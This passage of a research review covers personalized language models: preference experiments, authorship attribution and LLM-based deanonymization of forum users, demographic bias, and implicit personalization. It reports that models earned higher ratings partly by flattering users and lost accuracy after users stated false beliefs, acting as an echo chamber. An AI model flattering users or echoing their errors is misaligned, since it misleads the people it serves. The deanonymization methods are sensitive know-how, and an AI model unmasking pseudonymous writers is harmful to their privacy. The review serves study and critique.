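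- The general model was an unmodified Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.
- The pooled model was the same model, fine-tuned on everyone's ratings together.
- The personalized model was fine-tuned on the same ratings, but also learned a short code for each person.
- The prompted model received a description of the person, either their demographics alone or with a summary of their views and past conversations.

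After seeing one answer from each of the four models, people chose the personalized model 32% of the time, the pooled model 28%, the general model 22% and the prompted model 18%. After talking to all four, they rated the personalized model 5.8 points above the general one on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. So about three-quarters of the improvement came from training on other people's preferences, and each person's individual code added only 1.5 points.

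The prompted model did worse than no personalization, largely because its answers were shorter. It was also a small open model with a simple prompt, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with the strongest current models.

A model can get high ratings for reasons that have little to do with the individual. Both fine-tuned models wrote longer answers, which people tended to prefer. Their answers were also more specific, more flattering and more like a friend's, and each of these traits was associated with higher ratings even when answers were the same length. The personalized model still had an advantage over the general one after the researchers adjusted for length.

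Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, playing each participant based on their profile. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real people did, but they picked a given person's favourite only 32% of the time, against 25% by chance. Even when GPT-4o could read the person's actual conversations, it picked the favourite only 40% of the time. By comparison, people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users also strongly favoured whichever model came first in their instructions. A better simulator might do better, but the result is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on simulated users, such as *PersonalLLM*.

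The participants also rated how acceptable they found different sources of personal information. Methods that rely on what people deliberately tell a system, such as stated preferences and ratings, averaged 74 out of 100. Methods that infer things from chat history, demographics or psychological traits averaged 53.

Asking people directly can also work when they have no history. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that learns which preferences tend to go together (people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too). It asks a new user a few well-chosen questions and predicts their other preferences from the answers. Its predictions matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, which needed at least two and a half times as many interactions.

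## Evidence on privacy and fairness

A model that predicts one person's words unusually well can also help identify that person. An investigator with an anonymous post can run each candidate's model on it and pick the candidate whose model has the lowest perplexity. Identifying a text's author from its language is called authorship attribution.

In *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings*, Welch and colleagues tested whether language models could identify Reddit users from their posts. They trained a separate model on 10,000 posts by each of 100 prolific users, then tested the models on held-out posts. With generic embeddings, the best-fitting model belonged to the true author 34.8% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. Adding a user vector gave 34.9%, and personal embeddings gave 36.1%. Nearly all the identifying power came from training a model on each person's posts, and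 personal embeddings added only a little.

The researchers also suggest that the true author was usually among the top three candidates, inferring this from the average of 1 divided by the true author's rank, which was 0.462. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from that figure. First places alone contribute 0.361 to the average, and the other 64% of cases average about 0.16, roughly the value for sixth place.

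In 2022, Welch and colleagues built a classifier to measure authorship confusion. It picked the right author 42.88% of the time among 100 people and 2.42% of the time among 10,000. The second figure is low, but it is about 240 times the chance rate of 0.01%. Accuracy fell partly because there were more candidates and partly because the classifier had 2,000 training tokens per author instead of 200,000. It also judged one post at a time, while someone trying to identify an account would usually have many.

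### The researchers' warnings

In both 2020 papers, the researchers warned that others could use their methods for surveillance, which risks discrimination and coercion and threatens intellectual freedom. Someone could also impersonate a writer, or imitate a group's style to infiltrate its online community. The same methods might protect people by helping them disguise their writing. The researchers advised against using their methods for attribution or impersonation, but in the paper on personal embeddings they thought that "the difficulty of this task currently makes these minor risks".

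In 2022 Welch and colleagues repeated the surveillance warning without calling the risk minor, and added that companies might misuse the private data behind a personal model or fail to secure it. They wanted users to know how a system uses their data and what could go wrong. The paper on personal embeddings also mentions consent. They list some more mundane harms too, such as a keyboard suggesting a phrase where it is offensive or reinforcing a language learner's mistakes.

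### How hard identification is now

Identification has become much easier since 2020. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each user's posts, with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. Most pseudonymous users are probably harder to find than people who link to their LinkedIn profiles, so the success rate for them would be lower.

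A second experiment is closer to the Michigan work. The researchers split the Reddit comments of 5,000 people into an earlier and a later half, with a year's gap between them, and tried to match the halves among 10,000 candidates. A language model summarised each half, a search found the 15 most similar summaries, and a language model chose among them. Another model then ranked the proposed matches by plausibility. When the researchers set a cutoff in this ranking so that 99% of the matches they kept were correct, the system still matched about a third of the people. An older method, which compared the subreddits people had posted in, matched almost nobody.

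Large crowds also offer less protection than the 2022 classifier's results suggested. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, they found 68% of the true matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. In both cases, 90% of the matches they made were correct.

These systems rely heavily on content such as jobs, places and interests, as well as style, so they don't show that personal embeddings have become more dangerous. But the 2020 view depended on identification being difficult, which is no longer true for people who post a lot. Among Reddit users who discussed films in different communities, the system identified 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

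Results for a single text are more mixed. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports how often Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon correctly named a text's author. When Opus 5.5 answered about Reddit posts, it was right for 43.6% of writers whose names it had rated as familiar and 4.2% of the others. Gemini's figures were 65.9% and 6.0%. Being unknown gives a writer some protection, but 70 of Gemini's 126 correct answers on Reddit were about writers it had not rated as familiar.

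Models do poorly at identifying a text's author when they have no writing samples to compare it with. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), the open model Gemma received only the candidates' names. It was right 43.3% of the time with three candidates and 8.0% with fifteen, compared with chance rates of 33.3% and 6.7%. Models can do much better with a writing sample. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, cites an accuracy of about 85% among ten authors for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 when it had one example.

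### Who gets the blame for a mistake

Mistaken identifications may fall more heavily on some people than on others. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, studied Reddit users who displayed their gender, birth year or native language in a tag beside their username. They trained a classifier on about 5,000 words from each of 4, 8 or 16 people and tested it on ten later comments per person. When the true author was among the candidates, they found no sign that accuracy depended on the mix of groups or on the author's own group. (A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that there is none.)

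They then removed the true author from the candidates, so every answer had to be wrong. The Michigan researchers had used the same set-up to find similar writers. Here, the classifier was biased towards naming someone who shared the author's gender, generation, or status as a native or non-native speaker. The gender bias appeared with any number of candidates, while the generational bias was clearest with 16. Among non-native speakers, the bias was stronger when they all had the same first language.

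An investigator rarely knows whether the real author is among the candidates. If a moderator looks for the owner of a banned account in a group that doesn't include the owner, people who resemble the owner demographically are more likely to be blamed. The study covers only people who had written at least 6,280 words of long comments in English, and it tests one trait at a time.

### Which groups the demographic models helped

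The Michigan researchers' case for collecting group data is itself about fairness. Developers can't measure or fix a model's poor performance for minorities without knowing who belongs to which group. In *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings*, Welch and colleagues report that demographic matrices improved predictions for every group, including minorities. That is true of the larger sample but not of the 354 users who had revealed all four attributes. The table shows each group's perplexity with generic embeddings and, in brackets, how much the matrices changed it:

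| Group | Two or more attributes known | All four known |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 113.5 (−3.8%) | 115.2 (−2.3%) |
| Female | 100.9 (−3.1%) | 102.7 (−2.2%) |
| USA | 108.5 (−2.6%) | 108.1 (−2.8%) |
| UK | 115.3 (−1.6%) | 96.9 (no change) |
| Asia | 109.3 (−0.6%) | 145.3 (+0.1%) |
| Christian | 116.5 (−3.9%) | 108.5 (−2.4%) |
| Muslim | 112.7 (−3.7%) | 109.5 (−1.0%) |
| Hindu | 122.4 (−5.6%) | 158.1 (+0.9%) |
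| Religion unknown | 122.3 (−10.8%) | none |

Among the 354 users, predictions got slightly worse for Hindu users and didn't improve for users in Asia or the UK. With so few people spread over five religious groups and six regions, a few users could have produced these results. Still, Hindu and Asian users had by far the highest perplexity, so the method failed to help the people for whom the generic model's predictions were worst.

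The gaps between groups can grow even when every group gains. In the larger sample, perplexity fell by 2.6% for American users but only 0.6% for Asian users. Religion showed the opposite pattern, as perplexity fell by 5.6% for Hindu users and 3.0% for non-religious users. Smaller groups also did not always start out worse off. Women's text was easier to predict than men's, and Muslims' text was easier to predict than Christians', although the model had less text from women and Muslims.

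The largest gain, almost 11%, was for users whose religion was unknown, but this figure is doubtful. The three age categories (younger, older and unknown) cover every user in the sample, and perplexity fell by 3.3% to 3.5% in each. The fall for the whole sample should therefore lie in the same range, and the figures for gender and location are consistent with that. An 11% gain for the third of users with unknown religion doesn't fit this pattern. The paper gives the same starting perplexity, 122.3, for users of unknown gender, so its use for unknown religion may be a copying error. A starting value near 113 would bring the gain into line with the other groups.

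By the same reasoning, the 7% overall improvement reported for this sample looks too large, unless the researchers measured it against a different generic model. A gain of about 3.4% would be close to the 3% they found among the 354.

The labels also limit who can benefit. Welch and colleagues acknowledge that their male and female labels exclude non-binary people and may misgender others. The "Asia" label puts Indian and Japanese users in one group, which may be why that group gained so little. More than a fifth of the religion labels were wrong, so each religion's embedding was probably trained partly on text from people outside that religion. Guessing people's groups automatically would add more errors. The researchers suggest that demographic models may be acceptable when people volunteer the information and understand that it will change the model's predictions for them. They also warn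 that demographic embeddings could make bias worse, but they didn't test this.

### When a chatbot guesses who is asking

In implicit personalization, a chatbot infers a user's background from cues in a prompt, without any labels, and changes its answer accordingly. Mihalcea co-wrote a paper on this, *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024). For example, if someone asks "What color is a football?", the American spelling suggests that the answer is brown, whereas "colour" suggests a black and white ball.

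Researchers can't directly set what a model infers about a user, so Jin and colleagues changed the cue instead:

1. Take a prompt that suggests one background, for instance through American spelling.
2. Rewrite it to suggest another background while keeping the meaning the same.
3. Give both versions to the model and compare the answers.
4. Repeat this for many pairs, and test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

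For answers with a numerical score, the test repeatedly reverses the signs of randomly chosen pairs' differences and recalculates the average. The p-value is the share of these averages at least as far from zero as the real one. A low p-value means chance is an unlikely explanation, but not that the difference is large.

Jin and colleagues propose three questions for judging whether the behaviour is acceptable, each from a different school of moral philosophy. Does the adapted answer do more good than the ordinary one, and for whom? Does using the person's background break a law or regulation, such as one on privacy or discrimination? Would people agree to it after public discussion, with users informed and asked for consent?

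They applied the test to three cases. The first used 1,650 questions whose answers may differ between Britain and the United States. All seven models gave detectably different answers to the two versions of the questions, and the researchers regard this difference as helpful.

The second case looked for a harmful effect. GPT-4 rewrote 518 essay prompts from standard English tests in African-American English, and again with mistakes typical of people learning English. The models wrote essays for all three versions, and an automated scorer graded them. The researchers concluded that only Alpaca, an early open model, wrote essays of unequal quality. But their own results don't support this. With three comparisons per model, they set the threshold for a significant difference at a p-value of 0.017, and most models met it:

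| Model | Comparisons below 0.017 | Paper's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 of 3 | No gap |
| Llama 2, 70B | 1 of 3 | No gap |
| Llama 2, 13B | 2 of 3 | No gap |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0 of 3 | No gap |
| Vicuna, 13B | 2 of 3 | No gap |
| Vicuna, 7B | 2 of 3 | No gap |
| Alpaca | 2 of 3 | Gap |

By the stated rule, six of the seven models show a gap. Alpaca's is by far the largest, at up to 1.11 points, while no other model's exceeds 0.32. The paper defines the difference in two opposite ways, so it is hard to tell which students would lose out. Rewriting the prompts in African-American English may also have changed the task. In one prompt, a request for "specific reasons" became just "Why you say that?"

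In the third case, the user first stated a true or false belief, such as that the earth is round or flat, and then asked about something else, such as whether vaccines cause autism. GPT-4 answered 88.66% of questions correctly after a true belief, and its accuracy was 7.05 percentage points lower after a false one. Accuracy fell by 7.7 to 9.5 points for the Llama 2 and Vicuna models. Jin and colleagues describe this as an echo chamber that may please the user but harm society. The experiment doesn't show why accuracy fell. The models may have inferred that the user was open to misinformation, or the false sentence itself may have disrupted their answers. The prompts with false beliefs were also about two-thirds longer on average.

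### Different cues, different findings

Each of these cases used one kind of cue, and later work suggests the choice of cue can determine the result. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same facts about a user in six ways. Four of the ways put a name or an explicit description ("I am female") in either the user's message or the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The other two used earlier conversations, written either by real people or by a language model. Each of the ten personas had one trait, such as being Black, non-binary or a certain age.

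The models answered 1,666 questions, including requests for medical, legal and salary advice. The researchers compared ages, genders and ethnic groups on eight tasks, which made 24 comparisons for each cue to the user's identity. A name in the system prompt produced significant differences in only 1 of the 24, while a user's explicit statement of identity produced them in 20. Real conversation histories, which the researchers consider the most realistic cue, produced them in 9. At least one other cue led to exactly the same differences between groups in only 2 of those 9.

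So a test that uses only explicit statements may exaggerate the bias that people meet in ordinary use, and one that uses only names may miss it. Some differences were substantial. When users stated their age, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older people and advised them to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often. Non-binary personas got different results from male and female personas on six of the eight tasks, which the binary labels in the Reddit data could not have shown.

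The models were small or older ones, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini, and the researchers didn't control what the conversation histories were about. Some differences in medical advice may also be justified, since the same symptoms can mean different things for different people.

### Five days with a personalized chatbot

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested how personalization affects users, which comparing chatbots' answers can't show. The study randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots and asked them to talk to it for 15 to 20 minutes a day about their relationships. One chatbot had no personal information, one had summaries of the person's earlier sessions, and one had a profile drawn from a long survey. The results cover the 992 people who completed all five days and passed at least one attention check.

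People felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by, and rated it as more competent and useful, but this happened equally in all three groups. Personalization didn't measurably change how close they felt to the chatbot, how creepy they found it, how much they regretted sharing information, or how many of its impossible suggestions they accepted. All participants used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effects of using one from those of answering the same questions every day.

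A few differences did appear. After the first session, people with either personalized chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice than those with the ordinary one. The instructions on how to personalize, which both personalized chatbots shared, may have caused this. Memory can't explain it, because the memory chatbot had nothing to remember yet. By the end, people with the survey-based chatbot were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than those with the ordinary one.

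In the result most relevant to privacy, Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of personal details people revealed per conversation grew faster with the memory chatbot, although its users didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than other users did. The finding is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and the difference in average counts (3.34 against 3.04 for the ordinary chatbot) narrowly missed statistical significance. The chatbots had instructions to use what people had told them and not to guess at anything else, so the study doesn't test the effects of implicit personalization.
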